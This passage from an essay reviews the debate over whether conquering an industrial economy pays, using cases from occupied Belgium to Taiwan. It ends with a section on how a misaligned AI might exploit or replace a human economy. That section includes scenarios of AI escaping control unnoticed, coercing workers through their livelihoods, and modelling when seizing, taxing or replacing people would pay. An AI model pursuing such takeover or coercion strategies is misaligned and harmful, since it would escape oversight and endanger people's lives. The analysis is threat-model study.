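3. Ministries, police forces, banks and railways already keep track of people and goods, so an occupier can use them instead of building its own.
4. An occupier willing to shoot, deport or starve people can make resistance so dangerous that few attempt it.

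If all four are true, a small force can compel most of the population to cooperate, and conquest pays better the more developed the country is.

Most scholars had expected a modern, nationalist population to strike, sabotage machines and work slowly until the occupation cost more than it yielded. Liberman called this the "quagmire" view. His main critic, the political scientist Stephen Brooks, agrees in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Liberman refuted it, at least as a general rule. How much people resist, and how much their resistance matters, has to be established case by case.

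Liberman's claim applies only to ruthless occupiers. He expected an invader constrained by morality, foreign opinion or economic ties to meet mass refusal to cooperate and gain little. In his review for Times Higher Education, Danchev found the argument so heavily qualified as to be almost abstract. The qualification also risks circular reasoning, because anyone can explain a failed occupation by saying the occupier was not ruthless enough.

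### Cumulativity in numbers

Liberman's measure of a captured economy's value, cumulativity, can be written as a ratio:

C = e / m

Here e is the share of the captured country's output that the conqueror takes, and m is the share of its own output that it mobilises.

Suppose a conqueror has an output of 100 and puts 60 into a war. It captures a neighbour with an output of 50 and takes 15, or 30 percent. If the neighbour had been part of its own economy, the conqueror would have mobilised 60 percent of that output, or 30. Cumulativity is therefore 15 out of 30, or 50 percent, and the conqueror can fight as if its own output were 125. The table extends the example to three such neighbours.

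| Cumulativity | Effective output after one conquest | After three conquests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 250 |
| 50% | 125 | 175 |
| 25% | 112.5 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 100 | 100 |

High cumulativity is dangerous because each conquest adds resources for the next. In this example, the three neighbours outweighed the conqueror by 150 to 100 before the war. After it takes one of them at 50 percent cumulativity, it outweighs the other two by 125 to 100. Even at zero cumulativity, it would have drawn level with them by removing an enemy. Liberman deliberately leaves the benefit of removing an enemy out of his accounts, along with the cost of the fighting and any retaliation by other states.

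Cumulativity also depends on how heavily the conqueror mobilises its own economy. If it mobilises 15 percent at home and takes 15 percent from a neighbour, cumulativity is 100 percent. If it then mobilises 60 percent at home, cumulativity falls to 25 percent, even though the neighbour delivers as much as before. A low figure in a total war may therefore reflect a heavier burden on the conquered than a high figure in peacetime.

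### Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18

Belgium was the world's fifth industrial power in 1914, and half of its active population worked in manufacturing, according to *Belgium* (2018), an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Yet steel, sugar and beer production fell to about a third of the 1913 level during the occupation. Liberman concluded that Germany gained little from Belgium, and he ultimately blamed a lack of ruthlessness.

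The German record looks fairly harsh. Another article in the same encyclopedia, *Organization of War Economies (Belgium)* (2022), describes how the occupiers confiscated stocks, took over firms that refused their orders, and from 1917 closed most of the rest. They allowed only about 1,800 of 260,000 businesses to continue. German officials made Belgian firms list their machines, and German industrialists could then choose the ones they wanted, while other machines were scrapped.

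Evidence from occupied Belgium partly supports Liberman's account of coercion. Small firms accepted German orders more readily than large ones because their owners had most of their capital in machines that Germany threatened to remove. But the occupiers could not apply the same pressure to workers. An international relief programme was feeding much of the population, so unemployed Belgians could refuse to work for Germany without starving. Germany responded in 1916 by deporting workers. According to 1914-1918-online's *Occupation during the War (Belgium and France)*, the deportations damaged Germany's longer-term policy in Belgium.

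The British blockade did at least as much harm to production. Belgian industry imported its raw materials and exported much of what it made. In 1915 Jean Jadot, governor of the bank Société Générale, and the main employers' organisation proposed importing materials under the supervision of the relief committee and its neutral sponsors. The plan failed because Germany would not promise to leave the materials and finished goods alone, and Britain would not let them through without that promise. Germany also restricted Belgian production to protect its own companies. For example, it banned cement exports so that German cement makers would keep their markets after the war.

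The two occupations of Belgium also differed politically. In the First World War, the Belgian army was still fighting in the west of the country, so an industrialist who supplied Germany was helping to arm the troops it was fighting. After May 1940, Belgium no longer had an army in the field, and its ministries worked with the occupier.

Luxembourg was easier to exploit because it had almost no army, its government remained in place, and its steelworks were already in the German customs area and relied on German coke. An occupier that already has such ties has less to organise, but it also gains less than it seems to, since it was already buying the steel.

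### The Ruhr, 1923–24

France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, because Germany was not delivering all the reparations it owed. Sally Marks, in *The Myths of Reparations*, counts 34 defaults on coal in 36 months. Between January 1920 and January 1922, Germany delivered 37.6 million of the 53.2 million tons of coal due, or about 70 percent. The Allies received this coal without an occupation, so the occupation would pay only if it brought in more than this after expenses.

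In January 1923 French, Belgian and Italian engineers arrived in the Ruhr with small contingents of French and Belgian troops. The German government told miners, railwaymen and officials not to cooperate, and supported those who stopped work. For months the occupiers got little coal. They expelled officials and brought in their own railway crews, while the German government printed money to keep the resistance going and the mark collapsed. In September the government ended the resistance. The mine owners then agreed to resume deliveries, and the occupation began to produce a return.

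Time concluded in 1925 that France had been "morally a heavy loser if materially a slight gainer" from the first 15 months. Liberman attributes the early failure to insufficient ruthlessness and the later gains to greater pressure. The pressure did increase, but the miners also lost their income from Berlin and had to work or go hungry.

In both Belgium and the Ruhr, the occupier failed to get workers to cooperate while somebody outside its control was feeding or paying them. This suggests a narrower version of Liberman's claim, in which control over people's livelihoods matters more than the occupier's general brutality. Vichy gave Germany that control, because French workers depended on wages and rations from a government that was cooperating with the occupier.

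### Japan's empire

Japan acquired Taiwan in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910 and seized Manchuria in 1931. All three were mainly agricultural, so they test whether a conqueror can build an industrial economy and profit from it, or in Liberman's term "farm" a conquered society over the long run. They do not directly test whether an invader can take over a working industrial economy.

Taiwan supplied sugar and rice, and Korea supplied rice. Manchuria had coal, iron and soybeans, and after 1931 Japan built mines, steelworks and power stations there. Japan had to pay for much of this before it could gain anything. A steelworks may take many years to repay its cost, and Japan held Manchuria for only 14 years. Soviet troops then dismantled many of the factories and took the machinery to the Soviet Union. By the last year of the war, American submarines and mines had also cut Japan off from much of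 what its colonies produced.

Japan needed fairly few resources to control Taiwan and Korea, even without modern institutions there. In Taiwan it adapted an old Chinese system that made groups of households responsible for one another's conduct. In Korea it put down mass protests by force in 1919 and ruled for another 26 years. An organised and brutal state can therefore police a farming society too, though industrial societies may well be easier to watch, as Liberman says. The larger advantage of an industrial country to its conqueror was probably that it had more to take.

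### Soviet control of eastern Europe

The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany after 1945, mostly as reparations. Brooks argues that its later losses outweighed these gains. It got little from the other countries of eastern Europe in the same period. It later subsidised the region, partly by selling it oil and other materials cheaply in exchange for poor-quality manufactured goods. In 1988 a report put the subsidy at 17 billion dollars a year, which shocked the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov. An American estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire in 1980 at up to 3 percent of Soviet national product. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 percent of that cost, or about 1.9 percent of national product.

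Liberman acknowledged the subsidies but argued that the east European countries spent even more on their own armed forces, which served under Soviet command. Suppose these countries spent 25 billion dollars on their armies and Moscow gave them 17 billion in subsidies. The Soviet Union would gain 8 billion if their forces fought as well for it as Soviet forces that cost the same. It would lose if they were worth less than 68 percent as much as those Soviet forces. Brooks doubts that Polish, Czechoslovak and Hungarian soldiers would have fought loyally for a country that had invaded or threatened them, and Liberman himself found their reliability hard to judge.

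Liberman and Brooks also disagree about the cost of keeping order. Liberman points out that Moscow needed large-scale military intervention only three times, which suggests that most Soviet troops in Eastern Europe were there to face NATO. Brooks replies that people may have stayed quiet because the troops were there. Both readings fit the evidence. Similarly, the German divisions on the French coast were there to guard against an Allied invasion, but they may also have deterred French resistance.

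The subsidies are a greater problem for Liberman. If Moscow had to pay east Europeans to prevent unrest, repression alone was not enough. Some of the subsidy may have resulted from bad trading rules that both sides found difficult to change. But Soviet leaders came to see the region as a burden, and Brooks regards that as a main reason they let it go. Liberman is much more convincing about the first years in East Germany than about the decades that followed.

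### The German-occupied Soviet Union

Germany was most brutal in the Soviet Union, yet its recorded gains there up to March 1944 were only about 75 RM per person, from some 60 million inhabitants, compared with 880 RM per person in France. Even if unrecorded deliveries doubled the Soviet figure, it would be only about a sixth of the French one.

Poverty explains part of the difference. Soviet output per head before the war was roughly half of French output. If the French produced 100 per head and people needed 25 to survive, 75 would be available to an occupier. Soviet citizens producing 50 would have 25 to spare, a third as much. The recorded Soviet yield was a twelfth of the French yield, so on these figures something else reduced it by a further factor of four.

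There were several other causes. The retreating Soviet authorities moved factories east and destroyed much of what they left. The fighting never stopped, so the front line repeatedly crossed some regions. Partisans attacked the railways. German planners intended to feed their army by letting millions of Soviet people starve. The SS and the army murdered Jews and let Soviet prisoners of war die in enormous numbers.

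Such brutality can undermine coercion, because a threat makes people cooperate only if they expect cooperation to keep them safe. A Frenchman who worked in a protected factory could usually live at home and feed his family, however badly. Someone in Belarus might lose his house and his life even if he obeyed, so joining the partisans could be safer. Liberman's fourth premise should therefore say that the occupier must be willing to use violence but restrained enough to spare those who obey.

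West Europeans understood that obedience could protect them. Danchev quotes Liberman's judgement that they "appeared willing to collaborate indefinitely". Obedience offered no protection to Jews in the same countries, so even in the west this incentive applied only to people the Nazis did not intend to kill.

### Resistance or shortages

The German import figures fit Liberman's view that shortages, not resistance, held back western factories, but they cannot settle the matter.

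During the First World War, Belgian coal mines kept working while many other industries stopped or nearly stopped, although the same patriotic population worked in all of them. Unlike most other industries, mines did not need imported raw materials. 1914-1918-online attributes the fall in coal output to a shortage of miners, many of whom were in the army, and to hunger, which made the remaining miners less productive. This is good evidence that shortages mattered more than refusal to work, but the industries also differed politically. The exiled Belgian government had approved coal mining because the coal also heated Belgian homes.

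Open resistance seldom lasted long under the Nazis. In May and June 1941, about 100,000 miners in the Nord and the Pas-de-Calais went on strike over pay, food and working conditions. The Germans arrested and deported miners, and the strike ended in about two weeks. France lost a lot of coal it could not spare, but the mines supplied German industry for another three years.

The Dutch railway strike was more serious. In September 1944 the Dutch government in London called out the railwaymen as Allied troops approached, and around 30,000 stopped work. German crews ran the trains the army needed most. The occupation authorities retaliated by banning food shipments to the western cities for several weeks, which contributed to the famine that winter. An occupier could use people's dependence on transport to punish them, as Liberman's argument implies. But the strike lasted until liberation, so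 the punishment did not restore cooperation.

The strikers expected to be free within days. Three years earlier, most people in western Europe, like Vichy's ministers, had expected to live under German domination for a long time. People who think the occupier will win have a reason to seek a tolerable place under its rule, but once they expect its defeat, they have less to gain from obedience and must also consider what their neighbours will do to collaborators after the war.

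Germany's power over Belgian workers came from jobs, rationed coal and the threat of deportation. Food had less to do with their cooperation than some Belgians later claimed. They argued that industry had to work for Germany so that the country could eat, but Belgium imported almost no food during the second German occupation and lived on what its own farmers grew.

The number of saboteurs or executed hostages is a poor measure of economic resistance because it leaves out people who deliberately worked slowly. Liberman was probably right that resistance did not make occupation unprofitable, but the evidence is too weak to show that its effect was small.

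### What the cases can separate

The table compares the cases by how the population survived and what limited the occupier's gains.

| Occupation | Economy when captured | How people survived | Main gains | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1914–18 | Industrial | Work and foreign relief | Coal, stocks, machinery | Blockade, refusal to work |
| Ruhr, early 1923 | Industrial | Support from Berlin | Little coal | Organised refusal |
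| Ruhr, late 1923–24 | Industrial | Wages | Coal | International settlement |
| Western Europe, 1940–44 | Industrial | Wages and rations | Manufactures, food, labour | Coal and materials |
| Japan's empire | Mostly farming | Farming and wages | Food, later coal and iron | Investment, shipping |
| Eastern Europe, 1945–89 | Mixed | Wages and Soviet subsidies | Reparations, armed forces | Subsidies, doubtful loyalty |
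| Soviet Union, 1941–44 | Mostly farming | Farming, often near starvation | Food | Destruction, war, mass killing |

Liberman's cases differ in too many other respects to prove his claim that development and ruthlessness together make conquest pay. The occupations of the most developed countries were short, while Japan and the Soviet Union ruled mostly poorer ones for decades. In no case did a ruthless conqueror hold an entire advanced economy for a generation. East Germany comes closest, and the Soviet Union at first profited from it but later lost money on it.

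A short occupation can use up existing stocks. It may also benefit from people believing they have no alternative, a belief that is easiest to sustain after a quick victory. Western Europe in 1940 combined advanced industry, a ruthless occupier, large stocks and a war that seemed hopeless. Any of these could partly explain the result, and the two unsuccessful cases lacked several of them.

Comparisons within a single place are more informative. The Ruhr had the same mines and miners throughout 1923, so its level of development cannot explain why deliveries resumed. Comparing Germany's two occupations of Belgium also holds the country and the invader roughly constant. This comparison suggests that a defeated government's cooperation and control over incomes made a large difference. It does not isolate the effect of ruthlessness, because Germany treated Belgium harshly both times.

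Brooks also criticizes how Liberman chose his cases. The sample includes only countries that an invader defeated and then controlled well enough to try to extract something. A determined population makes both less likely. This is why the sample includes France but not Britain in 1940 or Afghanistan in the 1980s. If the qualities that make a society hard to defeat also make it hard to exploit, Liberman's cases overstate the average profitability of conquest.

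Brooks presents this as a potential bias, and its size is uncertain. France had fought with great determination from 1914 to 1918, so its quick defeat in 1940 probably had as much to do with generalship as with its people's willingness to resist. Also, if conquerors choose countries they expect to defeat easily, Liberman's sample may be a fair guide to likely conquests.

### Knowledge and dispersed production

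Brooks's main objection is that in the economy since 1945, conquering an advanced country would yield much less than it once did, even if nobody resisted. He made this argument in 1999 and expanded it into a book in 2005.

Others had already argued that modern economies were poor targets for conquest. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thought that an occupier would have to ban photocopiers, personal computers and foreign travel to prevent subversion, and that an advanced economy could not function without them. Liberman answered that information technology also helps the police, through cameras, tiny microphones and computerised records. He added that hardly anyone in an advanced country can live off the land, so the threat of "work or starve" should be more effective there than ever. Brooks accepts much of this and looks for reasons other than unrest why conquering a modern economy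 might not pay.

One reason is that knowledge is difficult to seize. In 1940 the Germans could put French machines and grain on trains, but a modern company's value may lie largely in what its employees know, and some of the best may flee. Brooks admits that an invader who closed the borders quickly could keep most of them. But moving more than a few specialists to the conqueror's country would destroy the teams that made them useful, and captured machines may be worth little without people trained to run them.

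Skilled work is also harder to supervise. A foreman can count the tank tracks a forge turns out in an hour, but he cannot tell whether an engineer staring at a screen is solving a problem or quietly refusing to. Closer supervision might catch some shirkers, but Brooks cites research suggesting that rigid hierarchies produce fewer new ideas.

New products also need investors, and few would put money into a conquered country. The economist Mancur Olson called an external invader a "roving bandit" because it usually plans for the short term and nothing prevents it from confiscating whatever people build. The conqueror could supply the capital itself, but then it would have less to invest at home.

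Brooks's other main reason is that companies now spread production across many countries. Suppose an invader captures a factory that makes car gearboxes, while the engines and body panels come from elsewhere. The invader must pay to build the missing factories, convert others or buy the parts abroad. It could sell the gearboxes, but foreign carmakers would look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the plant. As a rough sign of how far production had spread, about a third of American exports by 1989 moved between parts of the same company.

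Research is also dispersed. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. Anyone who seized one partner's laboratories would get only part of the technology and might lose access to the rest. Money can leave a country even faster. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in August 1990, the deposits had already been transferred abroad electronically.

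Companies can also buy much of what an invader would want. Brooks notes that by 1989 American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, so the United States had little economic reason to conquer Canada. Angell made a similar argument, mainly about trade and credit. Brooks's argument assumes that the foreign government will continue to let outsiders buy, and that the would-be conqueror cares more about profits than about political control.

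The historical evidence partly counters Brooks's argument. Western Europe already depended on distant suppliers in 1940, yet Germany made a net gain in France even after the blockade cut off those supplies. Many of the losses Brooks describes would also take years to accumulate. A conqueror fighting a short war needs factories to keep making existing products and can do without inventions that would have appeared a decade later. Germany, for example, wanted French aircraft engines much more than new French designs.

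But a further fall in output can reduce what an occupier takes by a much larger percentage. Suppose a country produced 100 before the war and its people need 25 to live. If lost supplies cut output to 55, as in France, the occupier can take 30. If output then falls by about a quarter, to 40, the occupier can take only 15, which is half as much. It can take nothing if output falls to 25.

An occupier can still extract something from a richer society after such losses. If its people could survive on 10 of the original 100, the occupier could still take 15 when output fell to 25. Brooks and Liberman may therefore both be right about part of the change since 1945. Advanced countries have a larger surplus, but they would probably lose more of their output if an invader cut them off from the world. Which effect is stronger depends on the country and on whether the conqueror can provide what is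 missing.

Brooks does not claim any one of his reasons is decisive, and he acknowledges no strong test exists. The only fairly advanced countries conquered between 1945 and 1999 were in eastern Europe, where some of the changes he describes had barely begun.

### Ukraine and Taiwan

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made whether conquest pays a practical question again. The territory Russia has taken includes heavy industry, farmland and Europe's largest nuclear power station, but it has not been able to use much of the industry. The siege of Mariupol wrecked two steelworks that had made more than a third of Ukraine's steel. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which had supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity, stopped generating in September 2022 and supplied none to the grid for the next three years. Russia found grain easier to take and export.

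Fighting, flight and disrupted supplies caused much of this damage, so the low industrial output does not show that ruthless coercion fails. Russian police and officials have suppressed most open opposition in the occupied regions, much as Liberman would have predicted. But unlike France, where Germany captured most factories intact within six weeks, Ukraine kept fighting, and Russia fought for months over individual cities. Russia has also had to subsidise the regions it annexed. Ukraine's experience therefore supports Brooks's suspicion that countries willing to resist an invasion are unprofitable to conquer, though destruction seems to have mattered more than popular resistance under occupation.

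Taiwan would be a much better test of his argument about dispersed production. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips there. It prints their smallest features with machines from ASML, a Dutch firm, and needs chemicals, spare parts and software from Japan, Europe and the United States. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories would stop working without constant contact with foreign suppliers. He had a good reason to say so, since the claim might discourage an invasion, but TSMC does depend on those suppliers.

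China could perhaps keep some plants running, especially those making older chips, for which it has more of its own equipment and engineers. The most advanced plants would be harder to keep running. ASML could stop servicing its machines, key staff might leave or refuse to help, and fighting could damage high-precision equipment. China could not yet replace everything that TSMC buys abroad.

An invader might still gain from plants that no longer worked. Brooks asks whether conquest increases a state's relative power, and by that standard China could benefit if the shutdown hurt the United States more than it hurt China. But China also relies on Taiwanese chips, and it would have to weigh losing them, along with the harm from sanctions and war, against the damage to its rivals.

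## What the case can say about an AI using a human economy

Some researchers worry that a future AI system could gain power over people while pursuing goals that people do not share. Such a system would need electricity, chips and repairs. It could build its own industry to supply them, or rely on existing factories and workers, as Germany did in France. If it relied on people, it would have a reason to keep them alive and working.

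No published work appears to apply the figures from occupied western Europe to an AI using a human economy. Writers looking for historical parallels tend to choose conquests with a wider gap in power. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, for example, compares a superintelligent AI with the Normans, who ruled larger and older societies from a small base, and with the European states that divided up Africa. The comparison with wartime Europe is therefore an inference. It can help identify what made living off a conquered economy profitable, but it cannot predict how much an AI would take.

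### People as suppliers

In the June 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman what might happen if AI systems escaped human control without anyone noticing. Shulman thought the AI systems could gain by waiting, because people would go on building data centres, chip factories and robots for their own purposes, and so provide the industry the systems needed. Once robots could run that industry, the AI systems could do without people.

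Patel pointed out that a human conqueror usually has a reason to spare a territory's population, since the people make up much of its value, but that an AI might not have that reason. Shulman replied that an AI without people would still have to rebuild industry. With current technology that would take a very large industrial base, so an AI would need people until it had either that base or much better technology.

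AI systems still depend heavily on the human economy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Lee debate how soon AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if everyone died. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions of people for work such as mining quartz, running power stations and repairing machines. She says the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is the main bottleneck in making the chips because AI companies already strain its capacity.

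Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, doubts that machines and manuals would be enough to keep the chip factories running. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could relearn the rest by trial and error.

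### Whether human factories could make what an AI needs

Captured factories may be unable to make what a conqueror with much better technology needs. This objection came up in an online discussion of *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He had argued that a technological lead of about 30 years could let one country overpower all the others, and gave the example of the Germany of 1939 transported to the world of 1910.

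One reader objected that this Germany would soon be unable to fight, because the world of 1910 lacked the trade and transport it relied on. Another participant replied that it could conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed and then use the industry there, or reorganise its own economy within a year or two. The first reader doubted that it would get that far. They argued that Germany had begun the war with too little fuel and munitions in reserve, and that the factories of 1910 could not have produced fuel and steel in the quantity or quality it needed, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. The other participant conceded that this might be right.

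The real Germany of 1940 had less of a problem, because French factories used much the same technology as German ones and could make parts for German aircraft. An AI would at first be in a similar position, since it would have developed within the existing economy and would run on chips that human factories already made. The objection would matter more if the AI later designed chips or machines that those factories could not produce. It would then have to improve the factories step by step, probably with the help of their workers.

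### Thompson's model

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that even an AI indifferent to human welfare might leave people a good part of what they produce. In his example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish and people cannot flee, it can either seize everything now or take a regular share, which Thompson calls taxing. Seizing everything brings in more immediately but leaves people little reason to produce more.

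Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year by taxing. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the AI places on a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if:

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, which means the future income the AI would lose by seizing everything must be worth at least as much as the extra it would get today.

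Suppose people produce 100 units a year if they keep everything, and one unit less for each percentage point that the ruler announces it will take.

| Share taken | Output | Ruler's income | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler's best tax rate is 50 percent, which brings in 25 units of zinc a year. It could instead surprise people by seizing all 100 units once, after which they would produce nothing. With S = 100, T = 25 and s = 0, taxing is the better choice only if the ruler values next year's zinc at three-quarters or more of this year's (δ ≥ 0.75).

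Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

1. People cannot impose credible sanctions on the AI.
2. They cannot move to the territory of a rival AI that would take less.
3. The AI is too impatient to care about future output.

He thinks people would have some protection even from an AI with only one chance to take from them. They could produce just enough to live on, which would leave little worth stealing, so the AI would have to pay in advance to get more.

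This last protection would be weak in an industrial society, where few people can feed themselves. The Ruhr miners resisted the French occupation in 1923 only while the German government was paying them.

Thompson also assumes that the AI wants as much output as it can get over time. Germany did not always act this way, since it let Soviet prisoners of war die in enormous numbers even though it was short of workers. A ruler that follows its economic interest may still leave people badly off. In the example, the tax rate that is best for the ruler leaves people with a quarter of what they would otherwise have had. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers slavery, since a patient owner would feed and educate slaves only as far as this raised their output.

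### An occupier and an AI compared

Germany relied on French officials and managers to run France, but an AI might be able to manage a country itself. Lee expects that an AI could direct a whole society through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could economically do everything people can, though he hopes people would not put up with it. The AI could then replace local officials, so they would have less bargaining power than the Belgians who delayed payments to Germany. Skilled technicians would have more bargaining power, as long as the AI could not do their work or teach it to others.

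Germany controlled jobs and rations in the occupied countries but could not break the blockade that cut off their imports. An AI that controlled only one country could lose even more output if that country were cut off. A French factory short of coal could often run at reduced speed, whereas a chip factory may have to stop if it lacks a single chemical or spare part. An AI with power over every country would face no blockade. It would also have more control over people's livelihoods than Germany did, and by Liberman's argument this would make people easier to coerce.

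Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and so has no natural lifespan. But a ruler also needs to feel secure to be patient. Nazi leaders talked of a thousand-year Reich, yet the war led them to run down French stocks and machinery within four years. They chose to mobilise a society "intensively in the short run" instead of "farming" it for longer, as Liberman put it in a quote in Times Higher Education. An AI that expected people to switch it off, or a newer system to overtake it, could be just as hurried.

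Rivalry could have a similar effect. In Thompson's model, each AI controls its own territory, so competition for people encourages restraint. Something like this happened in France, where Speer's protected factories attracted workers who wanted to avoid deportation. But German buyers also competed for the same goods on the French black market, and none had much reason to hold back to preserve future supplies. Several AI systems drawing on one population might behave like those buyers.

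West Europeans had less reason to cooperate once they expected Germany to lose, so an AI that seemed impossible to defeat might get cooperation for longer. But people would have little reason to build robots if they knew the AI would no longer need them afterwards.

In Shulman's scenario, the people working for the AI think they are working for themselves, so it needs no garrison or police to keep them at work. Germany never had this advantage in France, where holding the country probably used up a large part of what Germany took from it. A hidden takeover could have almost no occupation costs, at least until somebody discovered it.

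### When people are no longer needed

The comparison is weakest on the need for workers. Germany was so short of labour that deporting a Frenchman from an important factory could reduce its supplies. An AI that could build capable robots would have no such shortage.

In that case, the patience that protects people in Thompson's model could put them in danger. Suppose the ruler in the example already taxes people at 50 percent and gets 25 units a year. It can spend 100 units once on robots that will use the same land, power and ore to bring in 40 units a year from the following year. People have to build the robots, so the ruler must keep taxing them until the work is finished. The extra 15 units a year make the investment worthwhile if 15δ / (1 − δ) is at least 100, so δ must be about 0.87 or higher. The ruler would therefore seize everything if δ were below 0.75, tax people if it were between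 0.75 and 0.87, and replace them if it were higher. If the ruler could also seize people's remaining goods at the changeover, replacing them would be worthwhile at a somewhat lower δ.

Thompson's partial answer is that even an AI better than people at everything might leave them to produce zinc so that it could use its own capacity for harder problems. This argument, based on comparative advantage, works as long as the AI's capacity is scarce. But an AI that could easily add robots would compare the resources needed for another robot with the food, land and energy a person uses. Farm horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, but farmers had better uses for the land that grew the horses' feed.

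Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He writes that it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them through pollution or other side effects, and that people might be able to pay it to stop. That would require people to have something the AI wants, which is doubtful if it needs nothing from them.

Robots are still far from replacing the workforce behind AI. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. But Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports that only about 10 percent of the humanoids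 built in 2025 were in practical use, and Sellers' *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) found most of them still in laboratories and showrooms in October 2026.

The humanoid robots that do work are slow. An executive at the Chinese manufacturer UBTech said its robots are 30 to 50 percent as productive as humans, and only in a few tasks such as stacking boxes (Ngo 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). At a Chinese bearing factory described in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. According to the same article, humanoids are expected to need at least eight more years before they can do more technical work in car factories, such as welding and fitting wiring.

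Simpler industrial robots are much more common, but they still work alongside many people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press releases* of April 2026 report a record 267 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in western Europe, or one for about every 37 employees. Some robots have begun to work on AI hardware. A factory in Shanghai, for example, uses robotic arms to install memory cards in servers.

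The forecast TechNode cites is for 60,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. If shipments grew at a steady rate in between, manufacturers would ship about 1.1 million robots over the five years. If each robot worked at 40 percent of human speed but ran for three shifts a day, they could replace about 1.4 million workers. That is less than a tenth of the people AI systems need now, even if Cotra's "tens of millions" means only 20 million and every robot worked on supplying AI.

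An AI that controlled the economy could build robots much faster than this forecast assumes. Better software could also make existing robots more useful, and Cotra thinks weak control software limits them more than weak bodies do. She thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to sustain themselves within ten years. Lee thinks robot hands, durability and the cost of repairs are serious obstacles, and puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent.

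People could lose the protection of being economically needed well before AI systems were fully self-sufficient. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems still need, because a takeover becomes easier once an AI needs only a few thousand people, whom it could coerce or win over. Germany's need for French labour did not protect French Jews, and an AI that needed 100,000 technicians would have no economic reason to look after anyone else.
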